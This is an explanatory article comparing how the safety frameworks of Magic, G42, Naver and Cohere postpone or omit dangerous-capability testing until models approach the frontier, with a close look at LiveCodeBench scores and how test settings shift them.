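# Clauses that postpone dangerous-capability testing until a developer nears the frontier: Magic, Naver, Cohere and G42

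## What these clauses are and where they came from

A frontier-proximity trigger is a clause in an AI company's published safety rules that imposes a duty only once the company's models come close to the frontier, the capability level of the best AI models at the time. The duty is usually to test whether a model could give serious help with a severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. The frontier rises each time a leading company builds a better model. A follower developer, whose best model stays behind the frontier, can therefore publish rules for dangerous models without applying most of those rules while the gap lasts. These clauses appeared in 2024 and early 2025, in company safety documents that mostly followed a summit in Seoul.

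### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as three companies that few people would count as leaders: Cohere, G42 and Naver. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later list by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, adds Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax to the original sixteen, for a total of twenty.

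Each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists eight undertakings for the framework to cover. A company has to assess risks before it deploys a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. It has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. It must describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could do so. The remaining undertakings concern staff and resources, public reporting, and outsiders' role in checking the company's work.

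The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and every reference to models in the commitments means frontier models only. On a literal reading, a signatory well behind the leaders has committed to publish a framework but not to assess the risks of the models it has. The definition also doesn't specify how close a model must come to count as a match, or on which tests.

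The relative definition is older than the summit. Technology & Science Insights and Foresight's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a British government paper from the previous autumn, used the government's wording at the time, which referred to "today's most advanced models" and could be read as fixing the standard at a date. The Seoul version dropped "today's", so the standard more plainly rises with the field. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, guidance for a very small number of leading companies, had also already described responsible capability scaling (tying safeguards to what a model turns out to be able to do) as not designed for lower-capability systems. A developer behind the frontier that postpones testing until it gets close is arguably just copying the scope of the promise it signed.

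*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that most of the signatories did not employ people who evaluate dangerous capabilities. A company without such staff could hire them, pay outsiders, or write a framework under which it would not need evaluators yet.

### Frameworks, evaluations and thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to the results. Most are built from promises to strengthen safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. To learn whether a model has reached the threshold, the company runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could seriously help someone cause severe harm or cause it on its own.

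For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that enables someone without expert knowledge to make a biological weapon. To test for this, it gives people with technical training but no expertise in the field harmless tasks that require the same skills, and only some of them can use the model. If the model makes a large difference, the company may not release it until its refusals and filters are strong enough to deny that help to malicious users. The company also needs security good enough to keep most criminal groups and insiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it cannot manage this, it stops. This example follows METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models have not reached the frontier.

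The last step, stopping, is less common than it used to be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body of leading developers, reported that every framework then in existence included a commitment to restrict development and deployment. By December 2025 there were twelve frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework did not set conditions for halting either one.

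If a model has crossed a threshold and nobody has tested for it, no safeguard follows. A serious evaluation takes a good deal of work because it has to include elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Under the template, a company may conclude that a task is beyond its model only after trying as hard as a malicious actor with full access to the weights might try. Running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a score at the end, takes much less work, and proximity triggers use benchmark scores to decide whether the full evaluation is due.

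### Three forms of trigger

These clauses postpone testing in three ways. A fixed-score trigger is a stated benchmark score that stays the same as the frontier advances. A moving-frontier trigger is set relative to the best models at the time. Magic's policy contains both. G42 uses a cleared-model presumption, under which a model is presumed safe if it scores below another organisation's model that was already found to be below a capability threshold.

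An example with invented numbers shows how much these rules differ. Suppose the best model in the world scores 80 on some benchmark and a follower's model scores 45. Neither a fixed-score trigger at 50 nor a moving trigger set at the leader's score has fired. Under the cleared-model presumption, the result depends on the score of the best outside model that testers have cleared for biological risk. If that model scores 60, the follower's model is presumed safe; if it scores only 40, the presumption does not apply and the company has to examine its own model more closely. A year later, the follower has reached 55 and the leader 95. The fixed-score trigger has now fired but the moving trigger has not, although the follower's model has improved by ten points and may now be able to do things that nobody at the company has tested for.

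The forms also differ in who can change the point at which testing is required. Only the company can change a fixed score, by amending its policy. Competitors move the frontier whenever they finish a better model. A cleared-model presumption depends on the outside organisations that test models and declare them safe, and on how well they do it.

METR's template relies mainly on fixed scores. A developer stays under the light rules as long as its models score below set thresholds on general benchmarks, score below separate thresholds on benchmarks for biology, hacking and AI research, and have no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions is not met, the full evaluations apply. The template also lets a company argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of a model already tested. METR describes its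 example frameworks as illustrations, not recommendations, so a company that borrows the structure cannot claim that METR approved its thresholds.

Leading developers also skip tests, but on a different basis. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was notably more capable than the company's last model to have had one, regardless of rivals' progress. "Notably more capable" meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Models below both thresholds needed no further testing, although the responsible officer could still order it.

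Cohere's framework (2025) includes no duty to test for dangerous capabilities, so it has no such testing to postpone. Cohere considers a model ready for launch when tests show no significant regressions compared with the versions it launched before. That rule sets no threshold for biological or cyber capability, and no date or score at which one would begin to apply.

METR noted in its December 2025 comparison that some companies without frontier models had committed to intensive evaluations for dangerous capabilities "only after models approach frontier performance". Its examples are Magic, G42 and Microsoft, but not Naver or Cohere. The description fits Magic closely but G42 more loosely, because G42 promises preliminary tests from the outset and the cleared model it compares itself with could be some way behind the frontier. Larger firms use such clauses too. Microsoft runs a lighter assessment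 at least every six months and reserves the deeper one for any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities".

### The four companies

Magic is an American start-up that builds AI for writing software. According to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, Steinberger started it in 2022 to automate the software engineering needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Magic*, a profile by its investor CapitalG, describes it as a public benefit corporation whose aim is "aligned, superhuman AGI". Magic's AGI Readiness Policy dates from 2024. That year's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cited the policy in a footnote but compared only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

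Naver runs South Korea's biggest internet portal and trains its own language models under the name HyperCLOVA X. It unveiled its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, according to a news agency report in Eastern Mirror (2024), and published an English text on 7 August. In the English text, Naver (2024) sorted AI systems into three tiers and scheduled regular evaluations only for the frontier tier. Later that month, in a post on AI safety, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model, which appeared to make it subject to those evaluations. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July 2026, dropped the rule. It is organised around services and has no frontier tier.

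G42 is a technology group based in Abu Dhabi. It published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025 and presented it as following from its signature of the Seoul commitments (G42, 2025). It developed the framework with METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Both organisations have since assessed or compared frameworks that include G42's, and their role in developing it is relevant when reading their comments on it.

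Cohere sells language models to businesses and governments, which often run them on their own computers. It published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework in February 2025. In an announcement on February 11, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" and cared about the problems its customers face today.

The four documents share an origin, but their contents differ. METR finds capability thresholds in Magic's and G42's documents but not in Cohere's or Naver's 2024 framework, and a commitment on elicitation only in G42's.

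### In what sense a voluntary framework binds

The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, and signatories kept the right to change their approach if they gave their reasons in public. Publicity is the main thing that holds a company to its framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They cover only what companies have written, and a company may do more than it writes. The researchers cite evidence suggesting that companies respond to public assessment, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. That pressure works best when outsiders can check whether a company has kept a commitment, but the researchers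 found much of the frameworks' language too vague for this.

A buyer could also write a developer's framework into a purchase agreement, and would then have a remedy if the developer departed from it. Cohere offers its framework to government buyers through the reseller Carahsoft as evidence of how it manages risk, but marketing a framework to customers does not by itself create that remedy.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, a developer of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to supply a framework to the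 EU's AI Office. These rules apply only to companies above certain legal thresholds, and a follower developer may well fall below them. Even for a company the Californian law covers, the penalty for breaking its own framework depends on how that framework is worded. If the framework requires testing only once a model reaches a certain score, a company that skips the test below that score has not violated it.

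## What each of the four frameworks makes conditional, and on what

To work out what each company has promised, a reader needs to find the condition, the duty that begins once a model meets it, the rules that apply until then, and the exceptions.

### Magic: a fixed score and a moving frontier

Magic's policy covers four dangers and describes, for each, a level of ability that would call for strong safeguards. According to the passages METR reproduces, a model reaches the hacking level if it cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) or of breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less. It also reaches that level if, with its help, a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. A model reaches the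 biology level if it helps a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent or an expert make a novel threat. The other two dangers are a model that could effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers and one that could support itself through cybercrime while making any number of copies of itself.

Magic calls these levels illustrative and lists biology only as a potential concern. It promised to develop detailed tests, with expert advice, before deploying frontier coding models. Its conditions therefore determine both when Magic must have tests and when it must run them.

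Magic's main condition is its model's score on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming-contest problems, which it checks at the end of a training run. If the model gets more than 50% right, Magic must "incorporate a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations and planned mitigations" into its policy before "substantial further model development" and before it deploys such models publicly.

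Read literally, the 50% clause requires Magic to write tests into a policy. When Magic would run them, and which results would stop a release, would depend on what it wrote at that point. Magic probably intended more than this, since a company that wrote a full system of evaluations would presumably use it. Magic also promises elsewhere that safeguards will become mandatory for wide release if the evaluations show one of the four dangers, which makes sense only if somebody has run them. But to prove a breach of the 50% clause, an outsider would have to show that the tests were missing from the policy, not just that nobody had run them.

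Magic promises that if its models pass the benchmark thresholds before it has adequate dangerous-capability evaluations, it will stop developing models until the evaluations are ready. Neither Naver nor Cohere promises anything similar, and G42's pause covers a different case, in which the company has found that a model needs stronger security than it can provide. Under Magic's promise, time the company saves by putting off the evaluations may be lost from its training schedule later. The promise is weakened by the fact that Magic itself judges whether its evaluations are adequate.

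Other details narrow the clause. A model that passes 50% halfway through a long training run triggers nothing until the run ends. The clause does not define how much further development counts as "substantial". If only Magic's staff or a few private customers use a model, Magic has arguably not deployed it publicly, although the limit on further development would still apply.

Only a separate clause sets a time for the testing itself. Magic promised that before publicly deploying models that "exceed the current frontier of coding performance", it would evaluate them for dangerous capabilities and make sure it had sufficient protections. METR's summary of such policies refers instead to models that approach frontier performance. Read literally, Magic's clause would not require it to test a model that only equaled the best coding model in the world before releasing it.

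A model can score above the fixed 50% mark without beating the world's best model. Magic has clearly promised to write tests for such a model, but it is unclear whether it has promised to run them. The frontier clause, as METR quotes it, does not specify a benchmark. If the benchmark were LiveCodeBench, the range of scores between the two thresholds would be five points wide when the leading model scored 55% and 45 points wide when it scored 95%. Progress at other companies can therefore widen the range without any decision by Magic.

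Until a model passes 50%, Magic's engineers test it on public and private coding benchmarks, and the board receives the scores every quarter. Magic uses these scores to determine when it has to plan a biology test, although coding ability is at best indirect evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

Magic also promised to harden the protection of its model weights and restrict internal access to them "if and when we observe evidence" that its models are proficient in the four dangerous capabilities. That evidence would normally come from dangerous-capability evaluations, so until those are due, the security duty begins only if evidence turns up in some other way, such as a customer's report. Magic's two examples of safeguards for released models, refusal training and output monitoring, likewise become compulsory only after an evaluation has indicated danger. If a danger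 passes a "red-line", Magic's promised response extends to pausing development until it has mitigated or contained the danger.

Magic reserved the right to raise the fixed score if public evidence emerges that models scoring above it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. A rise in competitors' scores would not be enough to meet that condition. Magic may also change the benchmarks, which could have the same effect as raising the score, but it gave no comparable condition for doing so. Either change needs the board's approval, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety.

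### G42: tests from the outset, and a presumption

G42 began with two capability thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design novel weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage. G42 says on its website that it may later add thresholds for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

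G42 commits to some testing for these dangers unconditionally. According to the framework, as METR quotes it, G42 will "at the outset" run preliminary evaluations on open-source and in-house benchmarks relevant to each hazardous capability. This is the biggest difference from Magic, which tests models far behind the frontier only on programming problems. G42 tests even those models on benchmarks chosen for their relevance to biology or hacking. The more thorough study that may follow is conditional.

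That study is required if the preliminary results "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". An unclear result therefore leads to more testing, and G42 can stop only when it has some reason to think the model is safe. Magic's policy doesn't require such a reason below the 50% threshold.

One way G42 can get that reason is the cleared-model presumption. It applies if a G42 model performs worse on relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside organisation's model, and an evaluation has found the outside model "definitively below the capability threshold". In-house benchmarks do not count, so outsiders can check the claim more easily, provided they know which models and scores G42 used.

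The presumption applies to each danger separately. If a G42 model scores 48 on an open-source biology benchmark and a cleared outside model scores 55, G42 can apply the presumption to biology but not to hacking, for which it needs a cleared model with a higher score on hacking benchmarks. If there is none, G42 has to rely on its own preliminary results, and if those leave doubt, it must run the in-depth evaluation.

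The clause refers to benchmarks in the plural but leaves open what follows if the G42 model scores lower on some and higher on others. It also requires only one cleared model. If testers had cleared a model that scored 55 but found another, scoring 50, to be dangerous, G42 could still satisfy the wording by pointing to the first, even though the two results would suggest that the benchmark was a poor guide to danger.

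It is also unclear how the presumption fits with the duty to look further when danger cannot be ruled out. A model might score below a cleared one on every open benchmark but produce a worrying result in an in-house test. A presumption ordinarily gives way to contrary evidence, so the better reading is that G42 would then have to investigate. But the clause does not specify how much evidence would be enough, and a company under pressure to release could rely on the presumption and not investigate further.

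Unlike Magic's frontier clause, G42's presumption requires a comparison model that is safe, whether or not it leads the field. Once leading models cross the biological threshold, they can no longer serve as comparisons for biology. Competitors' progress therefore does not by itself let G42 apply the presumption to more capable models.

Larger developers also commonly screen a model first and study it more closely later. METR quotes Meta as running initial evaluations on an early version of a model and testing further if it performs well enough. The European code of practice provides for lighter tests at chosen points during development, but a signatory must still complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. G42 is unusual in relying on another organisation's test of another organisation's model.

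G42's in-depth evaluations are more demanding than its benchmarks. G42 promises elicitation, including efforts to overcome the model's refusals, but this promise probably applies to the in-depth evaluations, so a model that benefits from the presumption may never undergo elicitation. G42 also says it may test models built for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language.

The result determines the safeguards, which G42 grades from level 1 to level 4, separately for deployment and security. Level 1 is for models with minimal hazardous capabilities and requires no new measures against catastrophic misuse. At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get reliable help with weapons or automate powerful cyberattacks, and thieves should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If a model reaches a capability threshold, G42 promises to define a more advanced threshold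 with stricter measures. It suggests level 3 for these, which implies that the original thresholds call for level 2. G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary deployment level, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security level.

A mistaken presumption could matter a good deal because G42's website links security level 1 with possible open-source release, and a developer cannot take weights back once others have copied them.

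G42 also gave parts of its framework deadlines that did not depend on any model's score, although it had not finished its capability definitions when it published the framework. It planned to set up governance, basic security and capability definitions in the first six months, and to expand safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in the next six. Counted from publication in February 2025, those phases ended in August 2025 and February 2026.

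SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but its 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lists the lack of commitments to share evaluation results among G42's weaknesses. This matters particularly for the presumption, because outsiders cannot tell whether G42 applied it correctly without knowing which cleared model G42 chose and what scores it compared.

### Naver: a tier without a boundary

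The 2024 framework, which Naver now calls a beta, had a simpler condition, with evaluation depending on a system's tier. In the English PDF of the original, Naver (2024) sorted AI systems by technological level into hyperscale, frontier and future tiers. The table lists the evaluation cycle for hyperscale systems as "Non-existent". Frontier systems were to be evaluated every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Naver put off setting a schedule for future systems until their capabilities became clearer.

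No score, benchmark or amount of computing power separated the tiers. Naver defined frontier AI as systems with the highest capabilities that exist now or will arrive in the next few years, and described hyperscale AI only as hyperscale AI systems. Read strictly, the frontier definition covers only the best models in the world, so Naver's HyperCLOVA X would probably have fallen into the hyperscale tier, which had no evaluation cycle. On the closing pages of the same document, Naver describes itself as the third company or country in the world to build a "hyperscale sovereign language model" centred on the Korean language. The Korean text uses the same word to describe that model and to name the tier.

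When Naver called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model that August, it may have been using "frontier" only as the usual trade term for a very large model. It could as easily have used the other label, and then it would have had no schedule to follow.

In the Korean original, Naver (2024) gives evaluation schedules only for frontier and future systems and leaves hyperscale systems out of the table. In the English version, the entry for hyperscale systems is "Non-existent". The practical difference is small, because both versions focus evaluation on frontier systems. But Naver also wrote in the English web version that large language models should have periodic reviews, or an assessment after any major improvement in performance. HyperCLOVA X is a large language model whichever tier it belongs to, so readers would have reason to expect reviews that the table does not schedule.

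The tiers applied only to loss of control, which Naver defined as the severe disempowerment of the human species. The Korean text, unlike the English, explains why a tier might make sense for this risk. Naver noted the view that loss of control could appear once systems became technically advanced, and did not regard it as a risk that grows steadily with performance. If that view is right, examining weaker models would reveal little, and a company might reasonably examine only the strongest.

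Naver's 2024 framework put misuse, including the development of biochemical weapons, under separate rules with no tier condition. In the Korean version, Naver described misuse as a risk that exists however technically advanced a system is. The framework therefore did not postpone attention to biological weapons until a model neared the frontier, and it would be misleading to call it a frontier-proximity trigger without saying which risk the trigger covered.

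Naver promised a different kind of check for misuse. It would classify each system by whether its purpose was general or special and whether its need for safety guardrails was low or high. It would deploy general-purpose systems with a low need and then monitor them, but hold back those with a high need until it had added enough protection. It would offer special-purpose systems with a low need only to authorised users, and would not release those with a high need at all. In its June 2024 press release, Naver gave the example of AI for developing biochemical materials, which it would offer only to users with specific qualifications.

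These rules applied from the start and could stop a release, but they did not require anyone to measure what a model could do. They cover a system built to assist with biochemistry because it is special-purpose. A general chatbot that has learned a lot of biochemistry from its training data is harder to classify. Naver promised to keep special-use abilities out of general products, but it set no test for finding those abilities and no threshold for when the need for guardrails counted as high, so the outcome depended on how well its staff judged the risk.

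Naver described the quarterly evaluation for frontier systems only as a goal, and the section on loss of control specifies neither a test nor a result that would delay a release. The sixfold rule is easier to measure because Naver could estimate the increase from the amount of computing used in training. The rule compares a system with its own earlier state, much as Anthropic's policy did before it was replaced. Competitors' progress affects whether a Naver system belongs to the frontier tier, but once it does, the timing of its next evaluation depends only on the calendar and Naver's own progress.

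### Cohere: no trigger, and the reasons for having none

Version 1.0 of Cohere's framework has no clause that takes effect when the company nears the frontier. Cohere considered the approach that most other frameworks take, but decided not to use it to judge whether a product is ready.

Cohere gives two main reasons, the first of which is the state of the research. Other companies set thresholds for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out research autonomously, and treat the risk as unacceptable once a model reaches them. Cohere accepts that long-term risks deserve consideration, but argues that studies of how likely these abilities are to appear and cause real harm use immature and opaque methods, and often don't clearly explain how the harm would happen. In biology, for example, it says existing studies consider access to information but not the other steps leading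 to an attack, and don't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. Cohere wants better methods before anyone relies on such assessments, and bases its own decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

The other reason is that Cohere's market is businesses, so it judges each harm by its likelihood and severity in a business setting. It rates discrimination high on both, giving the example of a model that summarises résumés for hiring managers, because a biased summary could keep someone from getting a job and extensive research documents the problem. It rates insecure code written for a company's developers medium to high on both. For malware, it rates the severity high to very high but the likelihood low, reasoning that employers usually control how staff use their systems. Cohere acknowledges that the same model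 would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

Cohere's objection about research has some force. A model that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds little danger, so a biology test can mislead if it doesn't compare the model with a search engine. By early 2025, however, developers were testing more than models' knowledge of facts. METR reports that Anthropic ran trials to measure how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, and that OpenAI judged that versions of its deep research tool, before safeguards, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Neither finding covers the whole path to an attack. But weak research leaves the size of the danger uncertain, so Cohere's argument does not show that the danger is small. Cohere could have run the missing comparison on its own models or stated what evidence would lead it to adopt a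 threshold, but Version 1.0 does neither.

Cohere's argument from its market depends on controls that its customers operate. Where Cohere can see how customers use its models, it watches for malicious prompts and revokes access for accounts that abuse its systems. When customers run the models on their own computers, Cohere has no access to their data or computing environment and relies on them to monitor use. A bank's strict internal rules may well justify the low rating, but the rating is less justified for a customer with weak controls, and Cohere may be unable to tell that the controls are weak.

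Cohere does test every model, without waiting for a trigger. It evaluates models for performance, safety and security throughout development, and does a comprehensive final evaluation near launch. Its public example of a benchmark is BOLD, which looks for bias in open-ended text. Before major releases, an independent firm tries to break into the models and the software containers that hold them. Teams inside and outside the company also try to make the models misbehave. In one such exercise, they changed the wording of safety instructions to see whether a model would still follow them, and Cohere turned the results into a test for later versions. These checks cover harmful outputs and security weaknesses. The framework does not include measuring how much a model could help someone planning a biological attack.

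Cohere's "bright line" for launch, a rule against significant regressions, guards against carelessness that would make a new version refuse fewer harmful requests or leak more data than the old one, but it is much less suited to catching new dangers. If a new model has far more virology knowledge than its predecessor and refuses harmful requests just as reliably, nothing has regressed, although a single failed refusal may now do more harm. Small declines could also add up if Cohere compared each model only with the one before it. The wording allows this, but it also allows comparing each model with all earlier versions, which would prevent the problem.

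Exceptions to the line are hard to identify because they depend largely on what "significant" means. Customers may run additional tests before launching a product, and Cohere accepts that what is acceptable depends on the customer's setting. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes Cohere's risk management as high-level, with little about the formal structure behind it.

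### The same model under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer's model trails the leaders in every field and scores 45% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but is surprisingly good at biology. Magic's policy would not yet take the biology into account, because the programming score is below 50%. G42 would run biology benchmarks immediately, then study the model in depth unless the results ruled out danger or a cleared outside model had scored higher. Under Naver's 2024 rules, staff would ask what the product was for and how much protection it needed, but would review it quarterly for loss of control only if Naver called the model frontier. Cohere would test it for harmful outputs and security, and could launch it if it was no worse than earlier versions.

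| Framework | Condition | Duty that follows | What applies before or without it | Exceptions and open points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, fixed score | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run | Write a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards into the policy before substantial further development or public deployment; halt development if adequate evaluations are not ready | Coding benchmarks; stronger security only on evidence of dangerous proficiency | Board may raise the score or change the benchmark, with outside advice; no stated date for running the tests |
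| Magic, moving frontier | Model exceeds the current frontier of coding performance | Evaluate for dangerous capabilities and have sufficient protections before public deployment | The 50% clause | A model that only equals the frontier falls outside the wording |
| G42 (2025) | Preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability | In-depth evaluation; stronger safeguards if the model has reached a threshold | Preliminary biology and cyber benchmarks from the outset | Presumption of safety for a model that scores below an outside model found definitively below the threshold |
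| Naver (2024 beta) | Model belongs to the frontier tier | Evaluation for loss of control every three months, or at a sixfold performance increase | No evaluation cycle for hyperscale systems; misuse rules for every tier | No measurable boundary between tiers; schedule for future AI undecided |
| Cohere (version 1.0) | No frontier-proximity trigger | No duty to test for catastrophic capabilities at any level | Safety and security tests for all models; launch if there are no significant regressions | "Significant" is open to judgement; customers may add tests |

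## How closeness to the frontier is measured

To apply a clause triggered by closeness to the frontier, a developer must be able to measure how capable its model is. Magic relies on scores on programming problems, Naver's 2024 framework referred to the amount of computing used in training, and G42 compares models on public benchmarks for biology and hacking. Researchers have also combined many benchmarks into single indices of general capability. None of the conditions above uses such an index, but a future clause might.

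### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench, the test in Magic's fixed-score trigger, consists of problems from programming contests. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) built it with software that collects problems from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, records the date of each contest, and filters out problems that have images or accept several correct answers. Their paper, *LiveCodeBench*, covers 612 problems from contests held between May 2023 and August 2024. In the main task, a model reads a problem and writes a program, which the researchers run on hidden inputs, about 17 per problem on average. The program counts as a solution only if it gives the right output for every input.

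The dates are there because contest problems and their solutions soon spread across the internet, where developers gather training data. A model trained on a problem may reproduce the memorized answer instead of solving it, which researchers call contamination. Jain and colleagues therefore score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. In their tests, a 33-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. The drops were mainly on LeetCode problems; scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady.

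The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Because a model's answers to the same problem vary, Jain and colleagues generate ten answers to each problem and take the fraction that are correct. A model that gets six of the ten right scores 0.6 on that problem.

LiveCodeBench also includes three other tasks. In one, self-repair, the model is given the error its program produced and can try to fix it, so its score can't be lower than its score on the main task. The sentence that sets Magic's trigger, as METR quotes it, refers only to "50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", without specifying a task, date range or number of attempts. But it begins with "Based on these scores", so a reader could reasonably assume that Magic meant to test its models under the same conditions as the models it compared them with.

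A score of 50% was close to the frontier in 2024. METR's template for pre-frontier companies gives a pass@1 score of 48.8% for the original version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on problems from April and May 2024. If the 612 problems were spread evenly over their sixteen months, those two months would contain only about 77. For a model that solves half of all such problems in the long run, chance variation in the selection of problems would then produce a standard error of up to √(0.5 × 0.5 / 77), or 5.7 percentage points. Such a model could easily score 45% or 55%, so chance could easily account for the gap between 48.8% and 50%.

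Scores have since risen considerably. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports results for two small models on 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, uses a version of the benchmark with over 1,000 problems dating from May 2023 to 2025.

| Model | Score | Dates of problems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 48.8% | April to June 2024 | METR |
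| Qwen3-14B | 60.79% | August 2024 to May 2025 | Nous Research |
| NousCoder-14B | 67.87% | August 2024 to May 2025 | Nous Research |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (latest) | 49.63% | May 2023 to 2025 | Vals AI |
| OpenAI o1 | 50.26% | May 2023 to 2025 | Vals AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.52% | May 2023 to 2025 | Vals AI |

Scores from different windows are not strictly comparable. The newest models on the Vals leaderboard may have seen many of the problems in training, and a version that stops in 2025 contains no problems newer than the training data of a model trained on data from 2026. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that they are about equally hard, although the two scores come from different releases of the model. Contamination is unlikely to explain most of a 40-point rise.

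A model that crosses 50% today is therefore about as good at contest programming as the best models of mid-2024, but not necessarily near the frontier. Of the 143 entries on the Vals leaderboard, 117 score above 50%. Qwen3-14B, with only 14 billion parameters, passes the mark by more than ten points, and Nous Research raised its score by another seven with four days of training on 48 chips. The 50% mark is out of date as a test of closeness, but it has held up better as a precaution, because models now reach it long before they catch up with the leaders. A score below 50% is also more informative than it was in 2024, because it places a model behind most of the field, at least in this skill.

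LiveCodeBench is no better suited to Magic's moving-frontier trigger. The top ten models on its leaderboard are within three points of each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 82.60%, ranks below GPT 5 Mini, an older and much cheaper model, at 86.61%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why: a test whose questions are all of similar difficulty is sensitive only to differences between models near that level. Once most models solve most of the problems, the remaining differences come largely from test settings, faulty problems and chance. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models, so its top score will not rise as the frontier advances.

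Harder problems would separate the leading models again, but a 50% score would then represent a different level of ability. When researchers from eight universities released LiveCodeBench Pro in June 2025, the best models solved 53% of its medium problems and none of its hard ones without external tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. The original LiveCodeBench was designed to exclude problems that were too hard for the models of its time.

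### One model on both sides of 50%

Whether a model meets Magic's trigger can depend on conditions that the clause leaves open, such as which test problems count. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2024, and its developer tests it on 400 problems, half from before that date and half from after. The model solves 44% of the newer problems but 58% of the older ones, because it remembers some of their answers. Its score on all 400 problems is 51%, which meets the trigger, but it would not meet the trigger on the newer problems alone, which are the only ones Jain and colleagues would count.

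The score on the 200 newer problems also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If the model always solves 60 of them, never solves another 60, and has a 35% chance per attempt on each of the remaining 80, it can expect to solve 60 + 28 = 88 problems with one attempt, which gives the same 44%. With two attempts, counting a problem as solved if either one works, its chance on each of the 80 rises to 1 − 0.65², or about 58%, and its expected total rises to about 106 problems, or 53%. With eight attempts, it would reach about 69%.

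Real models' scores vary by similar amounts. Nous Research found that Qwen3-14B's score rose from 60.79% with one attempt to 75.11% with eight. NousCoder's score rose from 63.35% when its answers were limited to about 41,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 67.87% when the limit was doubled. On the Vals leaderboard, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scores 78.97% with its reasoning mode on and 46.09% with it off, so the same product would be above the 50% threshold in Magic's clause in one mode and below it in the other. An early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite pattern, scoring 46.87% with reasoning and 56.94% without it. A developer therefore has to try several settings, because the most elaborate one may not give the highest score.

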